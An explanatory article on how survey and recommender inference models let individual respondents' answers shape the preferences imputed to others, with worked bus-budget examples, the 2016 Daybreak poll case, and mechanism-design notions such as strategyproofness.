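# Strategic respondents whose answers shape the preferences imputed to others

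## Sampling, inference and imputed preferences

An imputed preference is one that a statistical model attributes to a person who did not state it. Pollsters, streaming services, government economists and AI companies all use imputed preferences because they cannot ask everyone about everything. They question some people, fit a model to the answers, and use it to predict what the rest would have said. They usually treat the answers as sincere. But a respondent who cares about the result and has some idea of how the model works can choose answers to influence that result, and much of the influence may come through the preferences the model imputes to people who were not asked.

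Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with their own interests will still reveal their private information. Survey economists and statisticians have worked on parts of the problem, often under other names.

### The common procedure

The cases differ a great deal in their details, but the people who run them go through the same four steps:

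1. Draw a sample from the population.
2. Collect answers from the people in it (the respondents).
3. Impute preferences to the people who gave no answer, with an inference model. This can be as plain as an average or as elaborate as a neural network.
4. Decide, with a decision rule that turns the stated and imputed preferences into an outcome.

The British polling firm YouGov questions just over 2,000 members of its panel each week, relates their voting intentions to their demographics and past votes, and projects the result onto the population of Great Britain. Netflix recommends titles by estimating how likely a member is to enjoy them, based partly on other members with similar tastes. In public-project valuation, economists assessing the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had 3,656 American adults vote for or against a tax-funded prevention programme. They estimated that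 the average household would pay at least $153, and multiplied that by about 112.6 million households to reach $17.2 billion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in AI training, annotators pick the better of two responses from a language model and developers fit a reward model (a function that scores any response), which has to generalise from those annotators to a much broader population of users.

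People whose preferences are imputed may well have taken part in the poll or consultation. When a YouGov respondent says "don't know", the firm's model assigns them a preference on the assumption that they will vote like others with the same demographics and past politics. Online consultations have far more missing answers. On platforms such as Polis, participants post propositions and vote on each other's, and nobody votes on more than a small fraction of them.

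Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, define imputation formally. Votes that participants cast stay as they are. A missing vote by participant u on proposition t becomes M(V, u, t), where V is the entire table of observed votes. Every observed vote is therefore, in principle, an input to every imputed one. How much a given vote counts depends on the model. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that proposition, so one extra vote in favour slightly shifts the imputed vote of everyone who skipped it.

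### Representative, accurate, truthful

Three questions about such a procedure are easily confused: whether the sample is representative, whether the model is accurate, and whether respondents have reason to tell the truth.

Representativeness is about who answered. *The total survey error framework*, from the textbook Bit by Bit, separates errors of representation (who the researcher talks to) from errors of measurement (what the researcher learns from them). Bad questions can ruin an estimate even when the sampling is perfect, and vice versa.

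Whether an analyst can correct for missing answers depends on why they are missing. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, treats refusals in social surveys and empty cells in an online shop's table of customers and products as the same missing-data problem, and sorts them by cause. If men withhold their weight more often than women do, for reasons unrelated to their weight, an analyst who knows everyone's sex can correct for the difference. This correction fails when people withhold an answer because of what it is, as in the example in *Take it or Leave it* (2012), where people with an embarrassing medical condition avoid a survey that might reveal it. A flat reward for taking part doesn't fix this, since it over-recruits people who value the reward more than they mind the survey. Even a payment that recruited exactly the right people would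 not by itself give them a reason to answer honestly.

Imputation can be quite accurate. YouGov used a model of this type to name the right winner in 63 of the 73 constituencies at the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) tested a more experimental approach, fine-tuning language models on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Probability samples extended with those models gave better estimates of the population's aggregate preferences than the samples did alone. But a model can get most individual answers right and still distort the total. Lequeu and colleagues illustrate this with a small table of votes in which the model gets 75% of the hidden votes right, but a proposition's approval rate drops from 80% to 40% because the mistakes are all in the same direction.

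A model that predicts answers accurately usually doesn't show that respondents were honest. Researchers typically test a model by hiding some of the answers and counting how many it predicts correctly. If respondents shade all their answers in one direction, the hidden answers have the same slant as the visible ones, and a good model will predict the slant. Pollsters can check their predictions against election results, but most applications have no such outside check. For example, nobody will ever observe what 112.6 million households would really have paid to prevent an oil spill.

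Truthfulness, then, needs an argument of its own. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the separation cleanly. They simply assume that the people labelling the data are representative of the population, and then ask what happens if one of them lies. (The answer, for some existing training methods, is that the result can be very bad.)

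### Honest error, strategic misreporting and sabotage

A false answer can come from someone who is mistaken, wants a better outcome for themselves, or wants the procedure to fail. The remedies differ even when all three give the same number.

Honest error includes slips and random noise, which tend to cancel out in a large sample, and mistakes that lean one way, which a larger sample would reproduce with more precision. YouGov asks panel members how they voted as soon as it can after an election, because people later misremember or report the vote they wish they had cast. More people also tell pollsters that they will vote than actually do, so the firm bases its turnout estimates mostly on demographics and on which groups voted in the past. Respondents can make these errors without trying to change anything.

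Strategic misreporting requires a stake, meaning that the respondent gains or loses from the outcome, apart from any payment for answering. The standard real-world case is the fashion chain Zara, which used its store managers' requests as an input to the forecasts that determined shipments. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, cite evidence that managers frequently inflated their requests when popular items were scarce. The managers had no quarrel with the forecasting system; they wanted stock. A stake can be less tangible than that. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people on how its models should behave, compared their views with its own written specification, and adopted changes from the disagreements. A respondent who foresaw this and wanted a particular change had a motive to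 overstate how much they disagreed. (Having a motive is of course not the same as acting on it.)

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) places strategic noise between random noise and adversarial noise, the kind a saboteur produces. Self-interested respondents will give clean data if the designer gets the incentives right. Saboteurs want the result to be bad, or at least don't mind if it is, and they aren't after what the incentives offer, so the designer can only limit the damage. Assuming that every respondent is a saboteur is the cautious choice, but Chen and colleagues consider that assumption often too pessimistic, and it generally leads to negative results.

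### What it means for honesty to be the best answer

Four standards of incentive recur in this literature. Write f for the whole chain from answers to outcome, inference model and decision rule together.

The strictest standard for individuals is that f be *strategyproof*: no respondent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. For a respondent with true preference t, this means

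u(f(t, r)) ≥ u(f(s, r))

for every false report s and every set r of reports from the others, where u measures how much the respondent likes the outcome. The median is the classic example. Five residents each name a budget and the town adopts the middle figure, say 45; a resident who wants 60 changes nothing by answering 100, and an answer below 45 can only drag the figure further away. The mean fails the test, since a respondent can pull it towards their own ideal by exaggerating. Strategyproofness is no guarantee of a sensible outcome, though. As Huang and colleagues note, a rule that ignores every report is strategyproof too.

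A rule is *approximately strategyproof* if the most a respondent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, is below a stated small amount, usually called ε. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) uses this definition for learning from reported data. If 1,000 residents each name a budget figure between 0 and 100 and the town takes the mean, one answer can move the result by at most 100/1,000, so nobody can bring the budget more than 0.1 closer to their ideal by lying. Whether 0.1 is small enough to ignore depends on the respondent's stake and on how much trouble lying is.

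Under a *group-strategyproof* rule, no coalition can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. Chen and colleagues mention a weaker version, which rules out only misreports that benefit every member. The median is also group-strategyproof, because a coalition that wants to raise it needs the help of someone at or below the median, who would lose by it. A rule can be strategyproof without being group-strategyproof. If two villages each receive the bus service that the other names, neither can affect its own service, so neither has a reason to lie. But if they agree to each name the service the other wants, both get what they want.

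The weakest of the four is *truth-telling as an equilibrium*, which means that honesty is a respondent's best answer if the others are honest. Suppose two passengers on the same bus each receive a dollar if their reports of whether it ran late agree. Each should tell the truth if the other does, but if one always says "on time", the other should too, and both are then paid whether or not the bus was late. The equilibrium describes what happens if respondents expect honesty from each other, but doesn't guarantee that they will. When respondents are uncertain about each other's information, the usual version is Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, which makes honesty the best answer on average, given the respondent's beliefs and honest answers from the others.

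A rule that uses chance may be strategyproof for every outcome of the draw, or only in expectation. Strategyproofness in expectation is more delicate because it depends on how a respondent weighs one large miss against several small ones.

All of these definitions contain a utility function u, so they are only as good as the designer's guess about what respondents want. In the regression papers of Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, each person wants the model's prediction *for them* to be close to their true value, which fits a Zara manager rather well. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, the labellers care about the fitted reward only because it affects how the finished system behaves. A guarantee designed for one motive doesn't necessarily hold for the other, and when a decision binds a whole population, a respondent has an interest in what the model attributes to everyone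 else.

### The bus budget

In a small example, a town of 1,000 people has to set a bus budget between 0 and 100. It has two districts, one with 200 residents and one with 800. The town hall samples one person from the small district and nine from the large one, and asks each for their ideal budget. It then imputes to every unsampled resident the mean answer of their district, and sets the budget at the mean of all 1,000 stated and imputed preferences.

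Call the lone respondent's answer a, and the mean of the nine answers b. All 200 residents of the small district end up with a preference of a. In the large district the nine keep their own answers, which sum to 9b, and the other 791 residents get b each, so the district's total is 800b. The budget is therefore

(200a + 800b) / 1,000 = 0.2a + 0.8b.

The lone respondent's ideal is 60, and the ideals of the nine average 40. If everyone answers truthfully, the budget is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44.

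A respondent's weight is how much the outcome moves when their answer moves by one unit. If the lone respondent says 61 instead of 60, the budget rises by 0.2 to 44.2, so their weight is 0.2. If one of the nine raises their answer by one unit, b rises by 1/9 and the budget by 0.8/9, or about 0.089. If the town had asked all 1,000 residents, each would have had a weight of 0.001. The lone respondent therefore has 200 times the weight they would have in a full poll, and 0.199 of their 0.2 comes from the preferences imputed to the 199 neighbours whom the town did not ask.

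If the town hall averaged the ten answers without imputing any others, every respondent would have a weight of 0.1 and the budget would be 42. That average would under-represent the small district, which has a fifth of the residents but only a tenth of the sample. Imputing by district corrects this and doubles the lone respondent's weight. Analysts routinely make corrections like this for good statistical reasons, using far more elaborate models.

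The town's model is crude as a description of individuals, since 199 people are unlikely to all want exactly what their one sampled neighbour wants. This needn't affect the budget, because the rule uses only the district means, and individual errors cancel if the sampled answers match those means. But the small district has only one respondent, and even an honest answer from one person is unlikely to match the district's mean.

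## How far one respondent's answer travels

In the bus-budget town, the only respondent from the small district determined the preferences the town hall imputed to 199 neighbours and had no effect on those it imputed to anyone in the large district. This sharp division results from a very simple inference model. Under other models, an answer affects more people but has less influence on each. It sometimes changes the preferences imputed to people who have little in common with the respondent, and sometimes shifts imputed preferences in the opposite direction from the answer.

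### Survey weights

A survey weight is the number of times a pollster counts one person's answer. For a respondent i in group j, the basic formula is

w_i = (N_j / N) / (n_j / n),

where N_j / N is the group's share of the population and n_j / n is its share of the sample. *How can one person completely change the results of a survey?* (2016) has a simple example: if women are half the population but only 25% of the sample, each woman gets a weight of 2 and each man 0.67, so a woman's answer counts three times as much as a man's. These weights average 1. Dividing w_i by n therefore gives the share of the population that the respondent stands for, which is also how far the estimated average moves when their answer moves by one unit. The lone bus respondent has a survey weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 in a sample of ten, and so moves the budget by 0.2.

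A respondent's influence on a survey's results depends on who else answered. Pollsters construct survey weights from the whole sample, unlike age and sex, which they record for each person, as Gelman (2007) points out in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*. CBS ran seven polls of identical design in the week before the 1988 presidential election, and the weight it gave men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because the samples happened to contain different mixes of the two.

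Pollsters often use *raking* to match a sample to the population on several characteristics. They adjust respondents' weights until the sample has the right totals for each characteristic, such as race or age group, though not necessarily for every combination. Someone who belongs to several underrepresented groups can end up with a very large weight.

### The Daybreak poll

This happened in 2016 to a 19-year-old in Illinois. The University of Southern California (USC) and the *Los Angeles Times* ran the "Daybreak" poll, which followed the same panel of around 3,000 people through the presidential campaign. Each day, according to USC, the pollsters invited a seventh of the panel to give the percent chance that they would vote, and that they would vote for Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or someone else. Every night they published a weighted average of the past week's answers. Trump led in this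 poll for much of the campaign, while most other national polls had Clinton ahead.

Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* examined the poll's public data and found that one panelist helped skew its results toward Trump. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* quotes the main findings. The man was black, 19 and sure he would vote for Trump. In some weeks he had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one. He alone could put Trump's support among black voters into double digits and improve Trump's national margin by one point.

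The poll's weighting rules explain how one respondent could have so much influence. *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016) lists the characteristics on which the pollsters raked: race, sex by education, sex by age, household size by income, and reported vote in 2012. Some categories were small, such as men aged 18 to 21, whose target was 3.52% of adult citizens. Many pollsters "trim", or cap, their weights, but the Daybreak team chose not to. Meijer explains that untrimmed weights give less bias, though larger standard errors, and that skipping the trimming step made the nightly program less likely to break.

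The reported effect is about what the arithmetic predicts. In a sample of 3,000, the average respondent represents a thirtieth of one percent of the population, so someone with 30 times that weight represents 1%. That is probably more than young black men's share of the population. The targets were 3.52% for young men and 12.81% for black citizens, and 12.81% of 3.52% is about 0.45%. The true share is likely to be somewhat higher, because younger Americans are more diverse. Raking matches the totals for young men and black citizens separately, so nothing in the procedure kept his weight within the share of young black men.

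The Los Angeles Times responded the next day with *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, which put his effect on Trump's support at "often less than a point". The article also reported that the panel included a second heavily weighted young black man, a strong Clinton supporter who pushed her vote up whenever he took part. Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, reproduces a similar statement from Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, that leaving out the Trump supporter would move the estimate of the popular vote by less than one percent.

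These figures differ less than the argument suggested, since one side was talking about the margin and the other about each candidate's support. Suppose the candidates are tied at 45% and the man, a Trump supporter, has 1% of the total weight. Without him, Trump drops to 44.4% and Clinton rises to 45.5%. Each candidate's share moves by about half a point and the margin by one point. If he had switched to Clinton instead, the margin would have moved by two points.

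The *Los Angeles Times* defended the weighting on the grounds that polls often miss young minority voters, and that some polls in 2012 had gone wrong by not representing the population's diversity. In *Weighting surveys* (2016), the statistician Thomas Lumley explains that weighting by groups that are too broad doesn't remove enough bias, while groups that are too narrow give "a few people" extreme weights. A panel makes this worse because it keeps the same people, so an unlucky draw in July still affects the poll in October. Lumley nevertheless thought that Cohn's story exaggerated the man's effect on polling averages, since aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight estimate each poll's usual lean and try to remove it.

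The final result suggests that he was a fairly small part of the poll's error. Its last estimate had Trump ahead by three points, and Clinton won the popular vote by two. USC later found that the sample contained too many rural voters, which the team hadn't weighted for. Correcting for that alone gave Clinton a one-point lead, which accounts for four of the five points of error. The poll had weighted so finely on age and sex that it came to depend on individual respondents, while leaving the large rural bias uncorrected.

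There is no sign that the young man was being strategic. Cohn wrote that the man had no idea of the role he was playing, so the case is evidence only of how far one respondent's answer can reach. But a panelist who wanted to exploit a large weight could have found plenty of useful information in what the team published. It had released its weighting method and, as Wang (2016) notes approvingly in *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll*, its detailed response data. In USC's *FAQs Daybreak Poll*, the pollsters even explained that a change of mind in an underrepresented group might move the results more than a change by other respondents.

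Panelists' own answers also helped determine their weights. The pollsters multiplied each person's candidate preference by their stated chance of voting, so a Trump supporter who said 100% counted twice as much as one who said 50%. They also weighted by how people said they had voted in 2012, which many people misremember or misreport. When the *Los Angeles Times* removed the 2012 vote from the weighting, the result generally shifted by one to two points, and the lead passed from Trump to Clinton in three of the 14 weeks.

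### Regression and the hat matrix

Weighting by group treats everyone in a group alike and, in its simplest form, keeps the groups separate. Regression instead imputes preferences from characteristics such as age or income, so one respondent's answer affects the preferences imputed to everyone who has those characteristics to some degree.

In ordinary least squares, let X be a table with one row per respondent and one column per coefficient, and let y be the list of answers. The fitted values are Hy, where

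H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Statisticians call H the *hat matrix*. Its entry H_ij is the amount by which the prediction for respondent i moves when respondent j's answer rises by one unit. The diagonal entry H_jj is respondent j's *leverage*, the effect of their answer on their own fitted value. The same formula covers unsampled people: j's answer moves the prediction for someone with characteristics x by xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_j. With a single characteristic and an intercept this reduces to

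1/n + (x − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / S,

where x̄ is the sample mean of the characteristic and S is the sum of squared deviations from it.

Suppose the town hall now ignores districts and fits a straight line relating people's ideal bus budget to their distance from the centre. Its five respondents live 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 km out, so the mean distance is 4 km and S is 50.

| Distance from the centre | Leverage of the respondent there | Effect of the 10 km respondent's answer on the prediction there |
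|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| 2 km | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| 3 km | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4 km | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 km | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The respondent at 10 km almost completely controls the prediction for people at that distance. If they add 10 to their answer, the imputed preference rises by 9.2 for every unsampled person 10 km out and falls by 1.6 for everyone 1 km out, because raising one end of the line lowers the other. For someone at 12 km, it rises by 11.6, which is more than the change in the answer itself.

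The leverages in the table add up to 2, the number of coefficients (an intercept and a slope). Huang and colleagues note in their work on strategyproof regression that leverages always sum to the number of free coefficients, and that each is 1/n if the model fits only a constant to n respondents. The average leverage is therefore the number of coefficients divided by the number of respondents. The respondents' characteristics determine only how the total is divided among them.

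High leverage doesn't always mean a large effect on the outcome. If the decision rule uses the average prediction over the whole population, a respondent's weight is the formula above with x set to the population's mean distance. When that mean is 4 km, the same as in the sample, every respondent has a weight of exactly 0.2, including the one at 10 km. A higher answer from this person raises the predictions for the far end of town but lowers those for the centre. With a population mean of 5 km, their weight is 0.32. With a mean of 2 km it is −0.04, and they would have to lower their answer to raise the budget. A respondent who exaggerates may therefore push the result the wrong way. The same answer can have a large effect under a rule that sets separate budgets for separate places.

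Questions with a yes or no answer usually call for logistic regression, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Logistic regression has no fixed hat matrix, because the effect of one answer depends on all the other answers. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, still define a weight for each respondent, as the derivative of the population estimate with respect to that respondent's answer, multiplied by the sample size to make it comparable to a survey weight. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach. Compared with conventional survey weights, more of the resulting weights are close to zero, the right tail is heavier, and some are negative.

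A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a respondent who lies on a yes-or-no question changes the answer from 0 to 1. Giordano and colleagues ran two tests with larger changes to the answers, and their weights predicted the movement of the estimate well in one and poorly in the other. The weights should predict the effect of one respondent in several thousand more reliably than the effect of a large group.

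### Partial pooling

The analyst of the bus survey faces an awkward choice about the small district. Taking its one respondent at their word makes 199 imputed preferences hang on a single answer, while ignoring districts altogether throws away a real difference. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the group has few respondents. For group k with n_k respondents and a mean answer of ȳ_k, the estimate is

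θ̂_k = B_k ȳ_k + (1 − B_k) μ̂, with B_k = n_k / (n_k + σ_y² / σ_θ²).

Here σ_y² is the variance of answers within groups and σ_θ² is the variance of true means between groups. The overall mean μ̂ is an average of the ȳ_k, with weights proportional to B_k, so every group's answers affect every other group's estimate through μ̂.

Say that opinions vary three times as much within districts as between them, so that σ_y² / σ_θ² = 3. For the small district, with one respondent, B is 1/4. For the large one, with nine, it is 9/12 = 3/4. With a as the lone respondent's answer and b as the mean of the nine, as before, the overall mean is 0.25a + 0.75b, and the district estimates are

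- small district: 0.25a + 0.75(0.25a + 0.75b) = 0.4375a + 0.5625b
- large district: 0.75b + 0.25(0.25a + 0.75b) = 0.0625a + 0.9375b.

If the lone respondent raises their answer by one unit, each unsampled neighbour's imputed preference now rises by 0.4375 instead of 1. But each of the 791 unsampled residents of the *large* district goes up too, by 0.0625, where previously they wouldn't have moved at all. The respondent's weight in the budget falls from 0.2 to 0.1375, and more than a third of what remains comes from people in a district where they don't live. (With the truthful answers of 60 and 40, the budget is 42.75, against 44 without pooling.)

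Pollsters apply this idea on a large scale in *multilevel regression with poststratification*, or MRP. They fit a partially pooled regression with effects for state, age, education and so on, predict an answer for every type of person, and average the predictions according to how many people of each type live in the population. MRP is attractive because it can produce estimates for places with very few respondents. Langer Research's *Predicting 2016 State Election Results* applied it to a national tracking poll with a median of 133 respondents per state, and got the presidential winner right everywhere except Michigan.

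Gelman said the Daybreak pollsters should have used MRP. The 19-year-old would then have influenced several coefficients, such as those for his combination of sex and ethnicity and his combination of age and education, but none of them very much. Gelman also disputed Kapteyn's defence that untrimmed weights at least gave an unbiased estimate, since classical weighting isn't unbiased either.

The evidence that MRP limits individual influence is more mixed than this suggests. Giordano and colleagues compared it with raking on several real surveys. In a Twitter survey that asked 4,364 married women whether they had kept their surnames, many of the raking weights exceeded 30, and MRP gave the more stable estimate. But when they used 6,341 responses from national polls in 2004 to estimate support for same-sex marriage in California alone, the sampling standard deviation under MRP was nearly three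 times that under raking. Raking kept individual influence low partly because it had no information about states in this comparison, and so treated Californians much like everyone else. Its estimate for California was 34.5%, close to the 33.3% in the raw national sample, whereas MRP gave 45.7%.

In the California estimate, respondents in many other states had negative weight, most strongly in the Midwest. More support for same-sex marriage among Midwestern respondents would therefore have lowered the figure for California. For Missouri, the states with negative weight included California and Pennsylvania. This is probably because the model used each state's religious make-up and its vote for John Kerry as predictors, and raising support at one end of such a scale lowers the fitted line at the other, as it did with distance from the town centre.

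### Matrix factorization

Weighting and regression require prior information about people. Recommender systems often have only a table of people's answers about items, with most cells empty, and predict the missing answers from the existing ones. Fan notes that many such methods assume the table has *low rank*, meaning that a few hidden dimensions account for most of the pattern.

Matrix factorization gives each person u a position p_u on those dimensions and each item i a position q_i. The predicted answer is the product p_u·q_i. A standard way to fit the model is to choose all the positions so as to minimise

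Σ (r_ui − p_u·q_i)² + λ(Σ ‖p_u‖² + Σ ‖q_i‖²),

where the first sum runs over the observed answers r_ui, and λ is a penalty that keeps the positions from becoming extreme. Nobody tells the model what the dimensions mean. In film ratings one of them might turn out to separate comedies from thrillers.

The smallest example has two people, two items, one dimension and no penalty. Ann scores the bus 2 and the tram 4. Ben scores the bus 3 and never gives an opinion on the tram. Ben's bus score is 1.5 times Ann's, so the model puts him 1.5 times as far along the dimension and imputes a tram score of 1.5 × 4 = 6. If Ann changes her bus score from 2 to 3, the model puts them at the same point, and Ben's imputed tram score falls to 4, even though Ann's tram score and Ben's bus score haven't changed. An opponent of the tram could therefore lower the tram scores imputed to others by giving the bus a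 higher score.

With more data each answer matters less, and if the people's positions stay fixed the effect has a familiar form. When respondent v raises their answer on an item by one unit, the prediction for person u on that item moves by

p_uᵀ (Σ p_w p_wᵀ + λI)⁻¹ p_v,

where the sum runs over everyone who rated the item and I is the identity matrix. This is an entry of the hat matrix again, with hidden positions in place of known characteristics and a penalty added. If four people at positions 1, 1, 1 and 3 have rated the item and λ is 1, the expression in brackets is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 13. A unit from the person at position 3 moves the prediction for someone at position 1 by 3/13, or 0.23. A unit from one of the others moves it by only 0.08.

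In a full refit, the people's positions change too, which shifts the other items they rated, which shifts the people who rated those items, and so on. No simple formula gives the total effect, so an analyst who wants to know it has to change the answer and fit the model again.

The important difference from regression is that a strategic respondent can change position. The resident who lives 10 km out can't easily move to 1 km, but a user of a recommender system can change position by answering differently on items they don't care about, and so has some choice over whose imputed preferences to affect. Polis fills a blank with the average vote on the same proposition, so answers on one item don't affect the values imputed on another. Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate each other's fact-checking notes, uses a model in which they can. One user's feedback can also change how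 a language model responds to everyone else, although the effect passes through far more parameters.

### What raises and lowers reach

Sparse groups and large models both raise reach by increasing respondents' leverage. If a regression has a separate coefficient for every group, each respondent's leverage is one divided by the number of respondents in their group, so someone alone in a group has a leverage of 1. The model then reproduces their answer exactly and assigns it to every unsampled member of the group. Adding coefficients raises the average leverage, which for 1,000 respondents is 0.01 in a model with ten coefficients and 0.2 in one with 200. When Gelman fitted increasingly detailed classical regressions to a 1988 CBS poll, the survey weights became more variable as he added age, education and their interactions.

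A respondent's answer also has more effect on the preferences imputed to others when the respondent has an unusual profile, even in a small model, as with the person at 10 km or the rater at position 3. Huang and colleagues use this in a fitting rule under which respondents do best by answering honestly. The rule uses the leverages to determine how much each person's error counts.

A larger sample lowers reach on average, but lowers it little within a sparse group unless some of the new respondents belong to that group. If the town hall surveyed all 800 residents of the large district and still only one from the small district, the lone respondent's weight without pooling would remain 0.2. With the partial pooling described above, it would fall from 0.1375 to about 0.08, but almost all of that drop would come from the large district, where the town hall would have no preferences left to impute.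 In the small district, a one-unit change in the lone respondent's answer would still move each neighbour's imputed preference by 0.40, compared with 0.4375 before.

Partial pooling is a form of *regularization*, which keeps a model from following individual answers too closely. The penalty λ in matrix factorization is another form. Giordano and colleagues show that in a Bayesian linear model the weights shrink as the prior (the assumption that coefficients are probably close to zero) becomes tighter. In the original ten-person sample, pooling reduces the sum of the respondents' effects on their own fitted values from 2 to 1.375. But pooling also introduces bias. If people in the small district really do want much more spent on buses than everyone else, a pooled model will understate the difference, even when all ten respondents are honest.

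Regularization can also make it harder for respondents to know in advance how much their answers will affect the estimates. Under raking or ordinary least squares, the weights depend only on the characteristics of the sample and the population, so anyone who has those can compute the weights before anyone answers. In a multilevel model, the analyst usually estimates the amount of pooling from the answers. The lone respondent's weight then depends partly on how much the districts appear to differ, which the analyst estimates partly from that respondent's own answer.

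## When respondents have reason to misreport

Respondents have reason to misreport only when they care about the outcome, believe their answer can move it, know which way their answer will move it, and would lose little by lying. A large weight alone is not a reason to lie. The heavily weighted young man in the Daybreak panel seems to have said what he thought.

### Exaggeration in the bus-budget town

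All four premises can easily hold in the town that sets its bus budget at 0.2a + 0.8b, where a is the lone respondent's answer and b is the mean of the other nine. With honest answers the budget is 44. The lone respondent wants 60, and by answering 100 can raise the budget to

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

This halves the distance between the budget and their ideal.

If everyone else is honest, any one of the nine respondents whose ideal is 40 can get almost exactly what they want by misreporting. This person has less than half the lone respondent's weight, but needs to move the budget less. Answering 0 instead of 40 lowers it by 3.6, to about 40.4.

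If both of these people exaggerate, the budget is 48.4. The other eight could exaggerate too, but if all nine answered 0, the budget would drop to 20. Suppose for simplicity that each of the nine has an ideal of 40. Once the lone respondent says 100, the nine get a budget of 40 if their answers average 25, because 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40. Nobody can then gain by changing their answer, since the nine have their ideal budget and the lone respondent is already at the top of the scale.

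The budget of 40 is close to the 44 that honest answers would have given, but the imputed preferences are much further off. The town hall attributes an ideal of 100, rather than 60, to each of the 199 unsampled people in the small district, and 25, rather than 40, to each of the 791 in the large one. The gap between the districts therefore looks like 75 instead of 20. Exaggeration from both sides can roughly cancel out in the decision and still make the data misleading for other uses, such as planning a separate timetable for each district.

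### Testing the four premises

Some people don't care about the outcome. In the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), a volume of workshop proceedings, Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina give the example of a non-smoker who hears about a new low-nicotine cigarette. But indifference is rarer when the question is about a public programme. Even someone who never takes the bus has a stake in a tax that pays for buses.

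The second premise depends on how much weight respondents believe their answers carry, which may bear little relation to the actual weight. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, consider a voter who is certain that the others already form a majority. This voter sees no point in voting either strategically or honestly, even if the vote is in fact tied.

Knowing which way to misreport is harder than it looks, because under some inference models respondents have to lower their own answer to raise an imputed preference. Respondents also may not know what they want. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study people who would have to spend effort to find out, such as customers asked to value a software product they haven't used. These people can't reliably misreport to their own advantage, but their sincere answers aren't very informative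 either. The paper shows that no experiment can guarantee that it will reveal the population's informed preferences, even with unlimited money and participants.

Lying in a questionnaire usually causes the respondent nothing worse than some discomfort. On a streaming service, where the "answers" are what people watch and click, a false answer may mean sitting through something dull, but some people still give one. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, quote a YouTube user who sometimes leaves the room with a disliked video playing, to stop the site from pigeonholing them.

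Even a mild dislike of lying may keep people honest when they have as little to gain from it as they would in a full poll of the town.

### Three kinds of stake

Respondents can care about the prediction a model makes for them, about a shared decision, or about the preferences the model attributes to other people. The same person may need to tell quite different lies in each case.

Take the town hall's straight-line model, with respondents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 km from the centre. Suppose their true ideals are 46, 42, 38, 34 and 60, and the first four answer honestly. The town's residents live 4 km out on average, so each answer has a weight of 0.2 in the common budget. If the respondent at 10 km is also honest, the budget is again 44, and the line predicts 56 for people at 10 km and 38 for people at 1 km.

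| What the respondent at 10 km wants | Best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate prediction for themselves | 64.3 | Prediction at 10 km rises from 56 to 60 |
| A common budget as close to 60 as possible | 100 | Budget rises from 44 to 52 |
| High imputed preferences in the centre | 0 | Prediction at 1 km rises from 38 to 47.6 |

The respondent's true ideal is 60 throughout.

The first kind of stake is the easiest to deal with, because the respondent and the designer both want an accurate prediction. The respondent lies only because the line falls short of their honest answer. A designer can remove the motive by changing the fitting rule or, wherever possible, by using people's own answers instead of predicting them. Zara's managers fit this case less well, since a manager may want more stock than an accurate forecast would justify.

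A respondent who wants a bigger common budget gains nothing by answering accurately. But the town hall could remove the motive to exaggerate by adopting the median answer or by charging people for the effect of their answers on everyone else.

Both remedies can leave the third kind of stake in place. Suppose the respondent works for a bus company and wants the town's published estimates to show strong demand in the centre. Switching to the median would protect the budget but would not change those estimates, and a charge for changing the budget wouldn't cover the harm done by changing the estimates. The town hall would have to limit how far one answer can influence the estimates for other people, or question more people in the centre.

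In the original bus example, the lone respondent changed the preferences imputed to 199 neighbours, but only to change the budget. If the town hall stopped using those preferences in its decision, the respondent would lose interest in them, but the bus company's employee would still care about them.

### Surveys with and without consequences

Economists who put a money value on public goods have long thought about these incentives. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, a commentary on their influential 2007 paper, Carson and Groves (2011) call a survey question *consequential* if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about, and *inconsequential* otherwise.

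Carson and Groves argue that if no answer can affect what happens to a respondent, every answer is equally good for them, and economic theory can't predict which one they will give. Respondents might well tell the truth out of habit or decency, but self-interest gives them no reason to. When a question is consequential, the respondent has a best answer, and in some formats the best answer is the true one, so a respondent can act strategically without lying.

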